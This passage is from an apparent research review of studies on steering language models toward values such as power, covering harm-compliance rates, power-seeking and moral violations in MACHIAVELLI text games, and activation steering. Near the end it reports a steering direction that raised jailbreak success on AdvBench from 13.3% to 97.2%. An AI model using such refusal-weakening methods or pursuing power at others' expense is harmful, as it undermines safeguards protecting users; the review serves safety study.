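| Terrorism | −1.50* | −0.11 | −0.20 | 0.95 |
| Violence | −1.32* | 0.50 | −0.77 | 0.89 |

Power was associated with more hate speech and discrimination, but with less help in six other categories, including violence, terrorism and privacy violation. Achievement was associated with less hate speech and adult content. Benevolence had no significant association with any category.

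Choi and colleagues write that power was negatively correlated with deception, but the coefficient in their figure is slightly positive and not significant. The significant negative correlation is in the next column, illegal activity, and the text doesn't mention it. The figure therefore gives no reason to think that training toward power made models less willing to help deceive people.

Universalism had positive coefficients in all 12 categories, meaning it was associated with higher harm rates, although only the coefficients for deception and political campaigning were significant. Power, the opposite value, had negative coefficients in nine categories. Among young adults in Duisburg, by contrast, universalism had the most negative association with violence.

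A developer who used Schwartz's value circle and the human studies to predict harm would have been right about power and hate speech, but most of their other predictions would have been wrong.

The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers do not give the units of the coefficients. If the units are percentage points per point on the six-point scale, raising the power target from 1 to 6 is associated with 7.5 percentage points more hate speech and about 14 points less help with privacy violations.

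The meaning of the power coefficient also depends on whether the regression included all ten values at once, which the researchers do not state. If it did, the coefficient compares models with different power targets but the same benevolence target. It therefore leaves out any harm that results from a loss of benevolence, the kind of harm that the argument from the circle predicts. If each value had its own regression, the coefficient includes that harm, but also the effects of every other difference between the profiles, such as lower conformity.

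### How much could be chance

Ten values and 25 categories give 250 coefficients. Twenty-one are significant at the 5% level, compared with about 12 or 13 expected by chance if values had no effect. Three are significant at the 1% level, compared with two or three expected by chance. Choi and colleagues do not mention correcting for the number of tests.

Power has eight significant coefficients out of 25, far more than the one or so expected by chance. Achievement and universalism have two each, and some or all of those could be due to chance. The eight coefficients for power are not independent evidence, however. If the power models complied less often with requests of any kind, their harm rates would be lower in many categories at once.

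The 154 models are not fully independent, because they come in groups of 11 with similar profiles. The 14 extreme profiles may have a large influence on the regression, since all their scores are 1 or 6. Separate results for the extreme and survey profiles would show whether the associations hold for realistic values.

Several categories appear in both sets of requests, so their results can be compared. Power was associated with less help for physical harm in HEx-PHI and for violence in BeaverTails, so that finding has some support from both sets. Most other findings do not. BeaverTails also has categories for privacy violation, child abuse and sexual content, but no value had a significant coefficient in any of them.

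The link between power and hate speech appears only in BeaverTails. HEx-PHI combines hate, harassment and violence in one category, and no value was significantly linked to it. This may be because power was linked to more hate speech but less violence, and the two effects canceled out.

The categories closest to exploiting people for gain are economic harm in HEx-PHI, and financial crime and non-violent unethical behavior in BeaverTails. None of the ten values was significantly associated with any of the three. This is perhaps the study's most relevant result for a developer who worries that a power-seeking model will help users take advantage of others, but it provides no evidence for or against that worry.

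### Do the explanations hold up?

Choi and colleagues argue that their results match what psychologists know about people. They suggest that power is linked to hate speech because verbal attacks help to assert dominance. One of their examples fits this explanation. When asked a question about Black History Month that had a racist premise, a model trained on power agreed with the premise.

They explain the negative coefficients for power differently. In the training data, they found that arguments labeled with power are often about the need to prevent violence. They conclude that the model learned to treat violent acts as threats to its authority.

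The first half of this explanation is plausible, but it weakens the claim that the models behave like people with the same values. If the models help less with violence because their training arguments condemned it, they learned the content of those arguments rather than a general concern with power. A different set of arguments about power could then produce the opposite result. The increase in hate speech might also come from particular arguments in the data, which the researchers do not examine. Training a second set of models on new arguments would test whether the results depend on the arguments used.

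The researchers also use training data to explain why stimulation was associated with less help for illegal activity. They point to one debate in the collection, about police entrapment, that contains a strict view of criminals. They explain results that match human psychology in psychological terms, but attribute some that don't to the data. Choosing between these two kinds of explanation, they could account for almost any pattern of coefficients.

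For achievement, they give the same explanation as the Duisburg study, that social standards of success condemn violence. This is a sensible explanation for the lower rate of hate speech, but the human evidence for it is weak, since achievement was almost unrelated to violence in that study. Their explanation for adult content relies on research linking low academic achievement to earlier sexual activity. That research concerns school performance and sexual behavior, so it doesn't show that valuing achievement affects how readily a model writes explicit text on request.

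The results for universalism are the hardest to explain. For political campaigning, the paper cites studies in which people who value universalism are more politically active. In one example, a universalism-trained model was asked for posts glorifying violence against the Capitol protesters and wrote that violence is sometimes necessary for justice and freedom. This suggests that concern for others could lead a model to justify violence in the name of a cause. The paper says the link with deception is not easily explained, and suggests that the models may have complied because they believed it would serve the common good.

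A simpler possibility is that models trained toward universalism cooperated more with every kind of request, since all 12 of their coefficients are positive. Testing them with harmless requests would show whether this is true.

### Telling a model to disregard universalism

The researchers also tested whether a prompt could reverse these effects. They gave the deception requests from HEx-PHI to the 11 models trained toward universalism and to the untuned Llama-2. Each request came with an instruction to disregard universalism in this context, a general instruction to be helpful and safe, or both.

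| Instruction added | Universalism-trained models: average score | Full compliance | Untuned model: average score | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.43 | 41% | 3.51 | 40% |
| Be safe | 2.91 | 25% | 3.34 | 36% |
| Disregard universalism | 2.69 | 25% | 3.39 | 36% |
| Both | 2.54 | 21% | 3.09 | 25% |

Telling the trained models to disregard universalism reduced their average harm score from 3.43 to 2.69. This instruction did not mention safety, but it worked at least as well as telling the models to be safe. Choi and colleagues see this as support for the link between universalism and deception.

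But the first row of the table undermines this reading. Without added instructions, the universalism-trained models were no more likely to help with deception than the untuned model. They were much less likely to help with political campaigning, fully complying with 32% of requests, compared with 51% for the untuned model. The positive coefficients for universalism mean only that these models did worse than models trained on other profiles.

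The prompt brought the deception score well below that of the original Llama-2. Universalism training had not raised the score above that level, so the prompt cannot have worked just by undoing the training. The models may have taken the words "in this particular context" as a sign that the request was unusual and called for caution. They also responded more strongly than the untuned model to the plain safety instruction, so they may have been more sensitive to added instructions in general. Telling the same models to disregard an unrelated value, such as security, would show whether the mention of universalism mattered.

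The effect was weaker in three newer models that had no value training. The instruction to disregard universalism lowered the deception score from 3.86 to 3.59 in Llama-3.1 8B, from 4.20 to 3.75 in Gemma-2 9B and from 4.58 to 4.30 in Qwen-2.5 7B. In Llama-3.1, the share of requests with full compliance hardly changed (46% to 47%). In Qwen, adding the instruction to a safety prompt raised the deception score from 3.92 to 4.32.

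The researchers chose deception, political campaigning and adult content for this experiment because these categories had the highest positive coefficients. They did not test whether telling a power-trained model to disregard power reduces hate speech, although that test would have addressed the concern about self-enhancement more directly.

### Llama-2 may never have learned to refuse

A more basic problem is that the untuned model scored much higher for harm than Llama-2-7b-Chat did in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), the study that introduced HEx-PHI. Llama-2-7b-Chat, the version that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, had an average harm score of 1.06 and fully complied with 0.3% of the requests. The untuned model in the value experiment scored 3.51 on deception and 4.31 on adult content, and fully complied with 40% and 65% of the requests in those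 categories.

The two studies' scores may not be exactly comparable, but the gap between them is far too large for that to explain it. Choi and colleagues almost certainly started from the base version of Llama-2, which predicts text and has not been trained to refuse requests. Some of the replies in their examples look like a base model's, because they continue the wording of the request instead of answering it.

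For a chatbot trained to refuse, the main question is whether steering toward power weakens its refusals. The experiment couldn't test this because a base model has no trained refusals to lose. It could only test whether values change what a model writes without them. Forgetting, which Alssum and colleagues consider the main cause of safety loss, is also unlikely to have played much of a role. That makes it easier to compare the effects of different values, but it leaves out the process that may do the most damage when a company fine-tunes a finished chatbot.

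Refusal training could change the results in either direction. A chat model might refuse hateful requests whatever its value profile, which would remove the association between power and hate speech. Or value training might erase the refusals, and the resulting increase in harm could be much larger than the differences in harm between values. In the 2023 study, fine-tuning the chat model on ten harmful examples raised its full compliance rate from 0.3% to 50%.

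The model's age and size matter too. Choi and colleagues trained only one larger model on values, Gemma-3 27B, and compared it with the 1B version using 56 of the profiles. Value training raised the rate of negative completions about groups from 6.8% to 19.6% in the small model, but only from 16.8% to 18.0% in the large one. Describing the profile in a prompt raised the large model's rate more, to 23.8%. They did not test either Gemma model on harmful requests, so it is unknown whether the associations for power and universalism would appear in a larger model.

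## Training on survey answers that favor power, then testing conduct in text games

The Llama-2 experiment measured written replies to harmful requests, whereas *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) measured the choices models made. In the paper's first version, titled *Survey-to-Behavior*, the researchers trained three newer models to rate power and achievement highly on a values survey. The models then played text adventure games in which a character can lie, steal or kill.

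Power-seeking and moral violations clearly rose in only one of the three models, and that rise has several possible explanations besides power.

### Training with ratings from 1 to 6

The three models are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B, which comes from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The training uses short statements that express one of 20 Schwartz values. Keeping promises to friends, for example, expresses benevolence (dependability). It has three steps:

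1. The model rates each statement from 1 to 6, which gives its baseline value profile.
2. The researchers change the ratings for the values they want to steer and keep the model's own ratings for all the others.
3. They fine-tune the model to answer with these numbers.

The control model is a copy fine-tuned on its own original ratings, so any general effect of survey training should appear in it too.

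Nie and colleagues designed four profiles, each with a different aim in the games:

- **Profile A** aims for a high game score. It sets both power values (dominance and resources) and achievement to 6, self-direction (action) to 5 and conformity (rules) to 1.
- **Profile B** aims for little power-seeking. It sets power to 1 and achievement to 3, and raises concern for others.
- **Profile C** aims for few moral violations.
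- **Profile D** aims for little harm to other characters' welfare.

### How the games score conduct

The games come from MACHIAVELLI, a 2023 benchmark of 134 choice-based stories with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, describe three measures based on labels attached to the actions:

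- Power-seeking adds up the player's influence on the world through physical energy, money, social standing and other characters' well-being.
- Moral violations are the scenes in which the player breaks a moral rule, such as those against killing, stealing or deception. The benchmark has 13 types.
- Disutility is the number of scenes in which the player's action makes other characters worse off. A small harm counts as much as a large one.

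Each total is then compared with that of a player who picks actions at random:

score = 100 × (model's total ÷ random player's average total)

A disutility score of 150 therefore means the model harmed others in 50% more scenes than the random player did. Nie and colleagues report game points on the same scale.

The games' instructions are to complete a list of achievements and earn as many points as possible, with no mention of ethics. The model must answer with a single number and cannot decline to act. No user asks for help either, so the games measure the model's conduct as a player rather than its compliance with harmful requests.

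The benchmark can detect a rise in bad conduct. Mujtaba and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in ten of the games, with winning as the only goal. These agents scored 164 for power-seeking, 162 for violations and 177 for disutility. *AI Deception* (2023) describes the same pattern in the original MACHIAVELLI study, where the agents best at reaching their goals behaved least ethically. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), researchers shifted the internal activations of Llama-2-Chat models toward immorality and power-seeking together, and both scores rose.

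However, small language models may follow the story too poorly for their values to affect their play, which would make their choices weak evidence of those values. An untuned Llama 2 7B earned 12.8% of the available points in Mujtaba and colleagues' test, compared with 12.0% for random play. Its power and violation scores were 101 and 104.

### Results for the four profiles

The table gives the average of five runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses. The control scores have no reported standard deviation.

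| Model and profile | Game score | Power-seeking | Disutility | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Llama 3.1 8B* | | | | |
| Control | 113.74 | 94.25 | 96.42 | 88.50 |
| Profile A | 107.42 (9.03) | 100.96 (3.98) | 102.36 (5.72) | 99.28 (1.85) |
| Profile B | 112.01 (8.08) | 96.56 (2.60) | 97.51 (4.10) | 92.81 (2.70) |
| Profile C | 105.49 (9.51) | 98.42 (2.30) | 100.59 (2.80) | 91.71 (1.76) |
| Profile D | 100.65 (8.01) | 94.45 (3.99) | 93.91 (5.11) | 92.36 (4.35) |
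| *Qwen3 8B* | | | | |
| Control | 117.89 | 128.34 | 193.52 | 97.30 |
| Profile A | 112.10 (6.94) | 127.02 (2.29) | 193.74 (1.87) | 95.28 (1.66) |
| Profile B | 121.55 (6.49) | 102.23 (2.39) | 101.97 (3.62) | 97.39 (3.31) |
| Profile C | 123.44 (7.66) | 127.70 (1.10) | 189.72 (3.02) | 92.96 (1.25) |
| Profile D | 112.87 (5.75) | 112.67 (8.79) | 141.25 (27.09) | 94.42 (2.50) |
| *Falcon3 7B* | | | | |
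| Control | 104.85 | 93.94 | 94.67 | 86.52 |
| Profile A | 111.19 (8.01) | 95.26 (5.00) | 95.37 (5.74) | 88.71 (4.66) |
| Profile B | 107.16 (7.65) | 94.20 (0.78) | 96.38 (3.24) | 84.96 (1.11) |
| Profile C | 102.31 (6.32) | 94.16 (2.16) | 96.71 (1.71) | 85.86 (1.64) |
| Profile D | 107.98 (3.82) | 95.34 (1.52) | 98.30 (2.00) | 86.59 (1.67) |

With Profile A, the scores for power-seeking and violations fell slightly in Qwen. In Falcon they rose by one or two points, well within the variation between runs.

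Only Llama changed in the expected direction. Its violations rose by 10.8 points, almost six times the standard deviation. Disutility rose by 5.9 points, about one standard deviation, and power-seeking rose by 6.7 points. The five runs used the same trained model with different random choices of action, so they do not show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

Nie and colleagues suggest that Profile A affected only Llama because Llama's scores were low to begin with, while Qwen already sought power and harmed others more than the other models did. This may explain Qwen's result, but Falcon's control scores were even lower than Llama's on all three measures of bad conduct, and Profile A hardly changed them. The researchers describe Falcon only as resistant to the method.

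Total violations could also stay the same while a model trained toward power kills more and lies less. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents on individual measures, killing and physical harm tended to rise and fall with power-seeking, while deception and spying moved the other way. They think this is because the games often offer a milder wrong, such as a lie, as the alternative to violence.

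The largest effect in the table came from Profile B, which steers models in the opposite direction. It reduced Qwen's power-seeking by about 20% and its disutility by 47%, with no loss of game score. The two reductions may overlap, since influence on others' well-being is one of the four sources of power. Profile B did not reduce power-seeking in Llama or Falcon.

### Llama may simply have played more like a random player

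Under Profile A, all four of Llama's scores moved closer to 100, the random player's score. Its violations and power-seeking rose, but its game score, which the profile was meant to raise, fell. We would expect this pattern if the model had become more erratic rather than more ambitious, since a more ambitious model should have earned more points.

Across all four profiles, 15 of Llama's 16 scores moved closer to 100. Power-seeking rose even under Profile B, which trains the model to give power the lowest rating, and violations rose under Profile C, which was meant to reduce them. Profiles B, C and D raised violations by three to four points, so perhaps a third of the increase under Profile A would have occurred with almost any change to Llama's ratings.

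The answer format could explain some of the rest. The survey training teaches a model to reply with a number from 1 to 6, and the model also chooses actions by number in the games. Profile A adds many 6s and some 1s to the training answers, which could make the model favor certain action numbers whatever the actions are. The control model does not rule this out, because it learned a different mix of numbers. Relabeling the actions with letters would test this explanation for both Llama's increase and Qwen's large drop under Profile B.

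General damage to the model is a less likely explanation. In an October 2026 revision, Nie and colleagues lowered one value at a time and tested the models' general abilities. Llama's average score fell from 68.4% to 67.1% on a test of general knowledge and from 77.8% to 75.8% on school mathematics. But they did not test Profile A this way, and a model that loses little on exams could still play worse in long games.

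### Power and disobedience changed together

Even if Llama's values did cause the increase, it would be unclear which value did so. Profile A sets conformity (rules) to 1, and a model trained to place little importance on obeying rules might break more of them regardless of how it was trained to rate power. Nie and colleagues attribute the result to high power and low conformity together.

Evidence from humans makes both causes plausible. *The motivation and inhibition of breaking the rules*, by Feldman, Chao and colleagues, examined values and unethical attitudes and behavior in three studies with 107,087 people. Self-enhancement was associated with more unethical conduct, and conservation, the group of values that includes conformity, with less. Openness to change was usually associated with more unethical conduct, though the strength of the link depended on the situation. Profile A also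 raises one of the openness values, self-direction (action).

Feldman and colleagues also found that self-transcendence and conservation were associated with restraint from different types of unethical behavior. Self-transcendence was linked to restraint where the behavior could harm others. If models are similar, low conformity should mainly increase offenses such as trespassing, and a loss of concern for others should mainly increase violence. A clearer experiment would train one model with only power raised, another with only conformity lowered and a third with both changes, then compare the types of violation each commits.

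Profile B has the same problem. It lowers power and raises concern for others, so Qwen's improvement could come from either change.

### The training holds other values in place

This experiment cannot test whether raising power lowers benevolence and universalism, because it trains the model to keep its original rating for every value outside the profile. If benevolence starts to fall as power rises, the training pushes it back up. The Llama-2 study had the opposite flaw, since its extreme power profile forced benevolence down. Prompting GPT-4o to value power did not constrain its other values.

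Benevolence may be an unreliable indicator of harm. If the training worked as intended, Llama under Profile A kept its original ratings for benevolence and universalism while its violations rose, so a developer monitoring those ratings would have missed the increase.

### Lowering one value at a time

In separate runs, Nie and colleagues trained the models to rate a single value low. This is the reverse of steering toward power, but it shows how well survey training carries over to other judgments. They measured how far ratings fell on statements the models had not seen in training, then tested moral judgment with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict.

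GPT-4o labeled each post with the value most central to the conflict. It also chose the verdict it expected from someone who holds that value strongly and the verdict it expected from someone who cares little about it. The shift in the table is the drop in the probability of the first verdict plus the rise in the probability of the second, in percentage points. A positive number means the judgment moved in the intended direction.

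| Value lowered | Fall in survey rating (Llama / Qwen / Falcon) | Reddit posts | Shift in verdicts (Llama / Qwen / Falcon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power (dominance) | 2.07 / 2.19 / 1.52 | 16 | 5.4 / 12.2 / 1.5 |
| Power (resources) | 1.30 / 3.50 / 1.22 | 12 | −1.3 / 4.2 / 2.2 |
| Achievement | 3.14 / 3.26 / 2.50 | 95 | 3.7 / 25.1 / 1.4 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 3.45 / 3.20 / 1.05 | 500 | 4.1 / 5.2 / 2.6 |
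| Benevolence (dependability) | 2.12 / 1.54 / 1.74 | 500 | 5.4 / 16.4 / 1.3 |
| Universalism (concern) | 1.32 / 1.24 / 1.23 | 500 | 5.2 / 32.6 / 6.1 |
| Universalism (nature) | 2.64 / 3.33 / 2.67 | 8 | 2.9 / 24.0 / −1.7 |
| Universalism (objectivity) | 2.96 / 1.15 / 0.96 | 63 | 1.2 / 2.4 / −1.4 |
| Universalism (tolerance) | 1.42 / 2.81 / 2.09 | 493 | −2.5 / −4.7 / 3.3 |

The survey ratings fell in every case, but the size of the fall did not reliably predict how much verdicts changed. In Qwen, the rating for universalism (concern) fell by only 1.24 points, but verdicts shifted by 32.6. The rating for universalism (tolerance) fell more than twice as far, but verdicts moved slightly the wrong way. The results for the two power values are too uncertain to interpret because they come from only 16 and 12 posts.

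Verdicts seem to change most reliably when the training statements resemble the dilemmas. Nie and colleagues explain the result for benevolence (dependability) this way, since many of the posts are about broken obligations to friends and family. Training may therefore have changed how the models judge promises rather than how much weight they give to other people's welfare in general.

Ratings for the untargeted values changed little. When the training lowered either power value, the others changed by an average of 0.07 to 0.20 points. These averages measure the size of each change but not its direction, so they do not show whether ratings for benevolence rose when those for power fell.

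### Raising power changed moral judgments only slightly

The 2026 revision is more relevant to steering toward power. It merges the 20 values into the original ten, which gives 243 posts about power, and adds runs that raise a value. In the table below, a positive number means verdicts moved toward those of a person who holds the value strongly.

| Value raised | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Falcon3 7B |
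|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Achievement | 8.5 | 14.2 | 3.5 |
| Benevolence | 5.3 | 0.7 (not significant) | 1.4 |
| Universalism | 5.1 | −2.5 | 0.3 |

Raising power had a small but statistically significant effect in all three models. Lowering power shifted Llama's verdicts by 7.4 points, about nine times as much as raising it did. The effect of lowering a value is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of raising it. Achievement had a larger effect than power in every model, which is another reason to predict their effects separately.

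The labels are reasonably sound. Two people checked 290 of them and, on average, rated the choice of value 4.1 out of 5 and the choice of verdicts 4.4. But a verdict that favors power is not necessarily harmful, and each model was tested only on posts about the value it was trained on. Testing the power-trained models on the 500 posts about benevolence would show whether they had also become more forgiving of people who let down their friends.

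## Adding power and achievement directions to a model's activations

The fine-tuning experiments set targets for benevolence as well as power, so they could not show whether raising one lowers the other. Activation steering can push a model toward power without setting a target for any other value. If benevolence then falls, the link between the two values must come from the model or from the examples that define the power direction.

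None of the experiments reports separately how steering toward power or achievement affected benevolence and universalism, so the evidence for a link is incomplete. In one experiment, adding a power direction made a model seek more power and break more moral rules in text games. Value directions inside models follow Schwartz's circle of values loosely, to a degree that depends on the method used to find them.

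### From contrasting answers to a direction

Abootorabi and colleagues built a collection of about 26,000 examples covering 20 values. Each example has a question, an answer that expresses one value and an answer that is neutral about it. With the standard method, contrastive activation addition, finding and using a direction for power (dominance) takes four steps:

1. Choose about 180 of the questions about dominance.
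2. Run the model on each question twice, once with the dominance answer and once with the neutral one, and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the neutral activations from the dominance activations for each question, then average the differences. This average is the dominance direction.
4. Scale the direction to a length of 1, multiply it by a chosen strength, and add it to the activations of that layer where the model produces its answer.

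In symbols, with *a* for the activations and α for the strength:

direction = average of [*a*(question, dominance answer) − *a*(question, neutral answer)]

steered activations = *a* + α × direction

Both answers respond to the same question, so their common topic largely cancels out in the subtraction. The researchers picked the layer where the two kinds of answers were easiest to tell apart, which was layer 15 in Qwen3.5-9B. In that model, steering worked best with α between about 15 and 20 and became less accurate at higher strengths.

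This procedure contrasts the dominance answer with a neutral answer, not a benevolent one, so it doesn't directly push the model to care less about other people. But people wrote most of the value answers as arguments for a position, while a language model wrote most of the neutral answers as objections. All 20 directions may therefore also capture the general difference between supporting a position and objecting to it. The researchers checked 100 of the generated answers by hand and judged 89 valid. The main faults were that an answer still expressed the value or differed too little from the human one.

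### How closely the directions follow the circle

To compare the directions with the circle, Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of all 20 from each one, which removes what they share. They then calculated the similarity of every pair and used a rank correlation to compare the 190 results with the cosines that the circle predicts. A correlation of 1 means that the pairs are in exactly the predicted order, and 0 means no relationship.

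They tested seven methods. Four compare the activations for contrasting answers, as in the steps above, and differ mainly in how they represent or apply the result. The other three use optimization to find a change in activations that makes the model more likely to give the desired answer.

| Method | Match with circle, base model | Match with circle, instruction-tuned model | Gain on target value, Qwen | Gain on target value, Llama |
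|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Compare activations* | | | | |
| Sparse activation steering | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 0.46 | 0.24 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| *Optimize outputs* | | | | |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
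| *No steering* | 0.22 | 0.13 | | |

The match columns are for Qwen3.5-9B. The gains are for the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They show how many percentage points more often each model chose the value answer over the neutral one when steered.

The best result, 0.51, came from sparse activation steering, which first translates the activations into a larger set of features that are mostly inactive at any one time. This is clear evidence of some circular structure. The ordinary linear correlation was also 0.51, so the circle accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in similarity between directions. A prediction for one particular pair, such as dominance and caring, could easily be wrong.

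Some of the structure may come from the examples, because the source arguments often have several value labels. Neighboring values can therefore share arguments, which would make their directions similar. To check this, the researchers built a new set that favored arguments with a single label, although these made up only about half of it. The correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for sparse activation steering and from 0.46 to 0.32 for contrastive activation addition. The match in the unsteered model fell too, so the change in the sample may explain part of the drop. Using new examples or paraphrasing the old ones made much less difference.

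The reported p-values, below one in a trillion for the best methods, are also too low, because the calculation assumes that the 190 pairs are independent, even though each direction appears in 19 of them.

### Why the steering method matters for a forecast

On Qwen, two of the three methods that optimize outputs moved the target value almost as far as the methods that compare activations, but the directions they produced showed almost no circular structure. Abootorabi and colleagues' explanation is that a direction averaged from activations reflects how the model represents the value, while optimizing outputs can produce any direction that changes the answer, even one that has little to do with the value's meaning.

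Suppose two developers steer the same model toward power, one by averaging activations and the other by optimizing outputs, and both increase the share of power answers by about ten percentage points. The first developer can use Schwartz's circle of values to roughly predict what will happen to benevolence, but the circle is almost no help in predicting the second developer's results. A forecast therefore has to account for the steering method as well as the target value.

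On Llama, the methods that optimize outputs still showed no circular structure, but they were also much worse at steering, which makes the comparison less clear. They gained only 6 to 7.5 points, while three of the methods that compare activations gained about 18 to 20.

### Instruction tuning weakens the circle

Most people use instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B matched the circle less well than the base version with every method. For sparse activation steering, the linear correlation fell to 0.33, so the circle accounts for only about 11% of the variation in the tuned model.

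The contrast between opposing groups of values may be more robust to tuning than the exact order of individual values. Abootorabi and colleagues also measured how much more similar the directions are within a group of closely related values than between opposing groups. With sparse activation steering, this gap was 0.40 in the base model and 0.39 in the tuned one. With contrastive activation addition, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26. A forecast that self-enhancement opposes self-transcendence might therefore remain more accurate after tuning than one that ranks individual values. But the measure also includes the opposition between openness to change and conservation, so it can't be used to tell how either opposition changed on its own.

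The comparison covers one pair of models. With contrastive activation addition, the match also rose with model size, from 0.25 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.46 in the 9-billion version. Gemma-4-31B reached only 0.38, so a larger model from another family is not necessarily more circular. The paper gives both 0.37 and 0.50 for the same method on Llama 3.1 8B, so small differences between models mean little.

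### What steering did to other values

Similar directions don't guarantee similar behavior, so Abootorabi and colleagues also steered the model toward each value and tested it on the questions for the other 19, which gave 380 measurements of spillover. They grouped the pairs of values by distance around the circle and scored how steadily the effect declined with distance, where 1 means a steady decline and 0 means no trend.

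On Qwen, the methods that compare activations scored between 0.33 and 0.83, and those that optimize outputs scored between 0.08 and 0.20. On Llama, the first group scored between 0.43 and 0.99, while the second had negative scores and tended to benefit opposing values more than neighboring ones, the opposite of what one would predict from the circle.

These scores average over all 20 steered values. The paper does not give separate results for steering toward power or achievement, so it doesn't show how either affected benevolence or universalism. Each value also had only about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves a result by about five percentage points. Results for individual pairs of values would be hard to interpret even if the paper listed them.

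The scores are also relative. Some directions change answers more than others, and some values are easier to raise, so the researchers subtracted each direction's average effect and each value's average change before looking for a pattern. As a result, a value can rise and still get a negative score. In a made-up example, steering toward dominance raises the other values by 6 points on average, steering toward other values raises caring by 7 points on average, and the average effect over all pairs is 5 points. The usual calculation then gives an expected rise in caring of 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 points under dominance steering. If caring rises by only 3 points, its adjusted score is 3 − 8 = −5, although the model chose caring answers more often than before.

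Abootorabi and colleagues say steering raises compatible values and suppresses opposing ones. The adjusted scores support only the weaker claim that opposing values do worse than compatible ones. If all the directions share a tendency to support a position rather than object to it, steering toward power could even raise the share of benevolent answers.

They argue that a method's match with the circle predicts its spillover better than its success on the target value does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, one measure of spillover had a correlation of 0.84 with the match and 0.78 with success. That difference is too small to settle the question with so few cases, although it was larger on a second measure.

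The experiment only tested which of two written answers the model chose. It did not measure harmful behavior, and the results do not show what the model would write in a conversation or whether it would help with a harmful request.

### Directions from a model's own answers

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* takes directions from chat models' own answers. The researchers collected 26,334 opening questions from real conversations with chatbots. A model answered them once without instructions about values and once with an instruction to prioritize a value, such as power. GPT-4o-mini then sorted each set of answers by whether they expressed the value.

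Each value has two directions, each computed by subtracting one group's average activations from the other's. The intrinsic direction uses answers given without a value instruction, and the prompted direction uses answers given with one.

In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the intrinsic directions raised scores for the target value on English questionnaires by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, and adding the prompted ones raised them by 2.44. The researchers then removed from each direction its component along the other. What was left of the prompted directions still raised scores by 1.31 points, compared with only 0.23 for the intrinsic ones. Prompting therefore seems to add something that the model does not use when it expresses a value unprompted.

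The prompted and intrinsic directions also make different words more likely. For power, the prompted direction promotes "power", "authority", "dominance" and "prestige", while the intrinsic one promotes "strategic", "industry", "market" and "business". For achievement, the prompted direction promotes "success" and "excellence", and the intrinsic one promotes "target", "data" and "development".

The researchers conclude that intrinsic directions lead a model to express values in a wider vocabulary. Topic could be another reason. Answers that express power and answers that don't can come from different questions, so a direction may partly capture topics where power comes up, such as business. Steering with it could make a model talk more about markets without strengthening its preference for control. Comparing two answers to the same question, as Abootorabi and colleagues did, reduces this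 problem.

### Is the power direction opposed to concern for others?

The part shared by the intrinsic and prompted directions partly follows Schwartz's circle. The researchers placed the ten shared directions on a two-dimensional map and fitted it to the circle. The fit for the four main groups was about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1. This test is lenient because only four points have to line up, but the ten individual values also fitted better than chance. These models are instruction-tuned, so some circular structure must survive that training.

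A more direct comparison shows less opposition. The researchers compared the power and benevolence directions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with directions for altruism and forgiveness from an earlier project. A similarity of 1 means two directions are the same, and −1 means they are exact opposites.

| Similarity to | Power, intrinsic | Power, prompted | Benevolence, intrinsic | Benevolence, prompted |
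|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Forgiveness | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The power directions are less aligned with altruism than the benevolence directions, as the circle implies, but they do not point away from it, and the prompted one points slightly toward it. The earlier project also used prompts to find its directions, which may make all the prompted directions look more alike. Even so, these results give little reason to expect that adding a power direction will remove a model's altruism. The intrinsic power direction does point moderately away from forgiveness.

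### Power steering in text games

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* also steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while it played the MACHIAVELLI text games that Nie and colleagues used. Its table gives the change relative to the unsteered model.

| Change in | Power, intrinsic | Power, prompted | Benevolence, intrinsic | Benevolence, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | +6.6% | +11.3% | −3.2% | −3.1% |
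| Moral violations | +9.0% | +12.3% | −9.8% | −7.5% |

Unlike Nie and colleagues' Profile A, this steering targeted only power, and violations still rose. Steering toward power and steering toward benevolence moved the scores in opposite directions, so general damage from steering is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The result supports a link between steering toward power and bad conduct, but it does not show that a loss of benevolence caused the conduct. The researchers do not report how the power direction changed the model's benevolence or universalism. Many of the games' moral rules concern harm to others, so steering could lead the model to break more of them by reducing its concern for other people, or by strengthening its pursuit of power without changing that concern.

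The results also come from one model and have no margins of error. The researchers did not run the games with a direction for achievement or for an unrelated value such as stimulation. If the stimulation direction also raised violations by 10%, the effect would not be specific to power.

### The part of a prompted direction that weakens refusals

The result on harmful requests in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* concerns prompting in general. For each of the ten values, the researchers subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.48. This suggests that instructions to express a value share an effect inside the model, whatever the value.

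They suspected that this common part makes a model more willing to follow instructions. To test this, they averaged the ten differences and added the result to the activations of two models, which were given harmful requests and a system prompt that encouraged them to comply.

| Model and set of requests | Attack success, prompt alone | Attack success, prompt and steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 13.3% | 97.2% |
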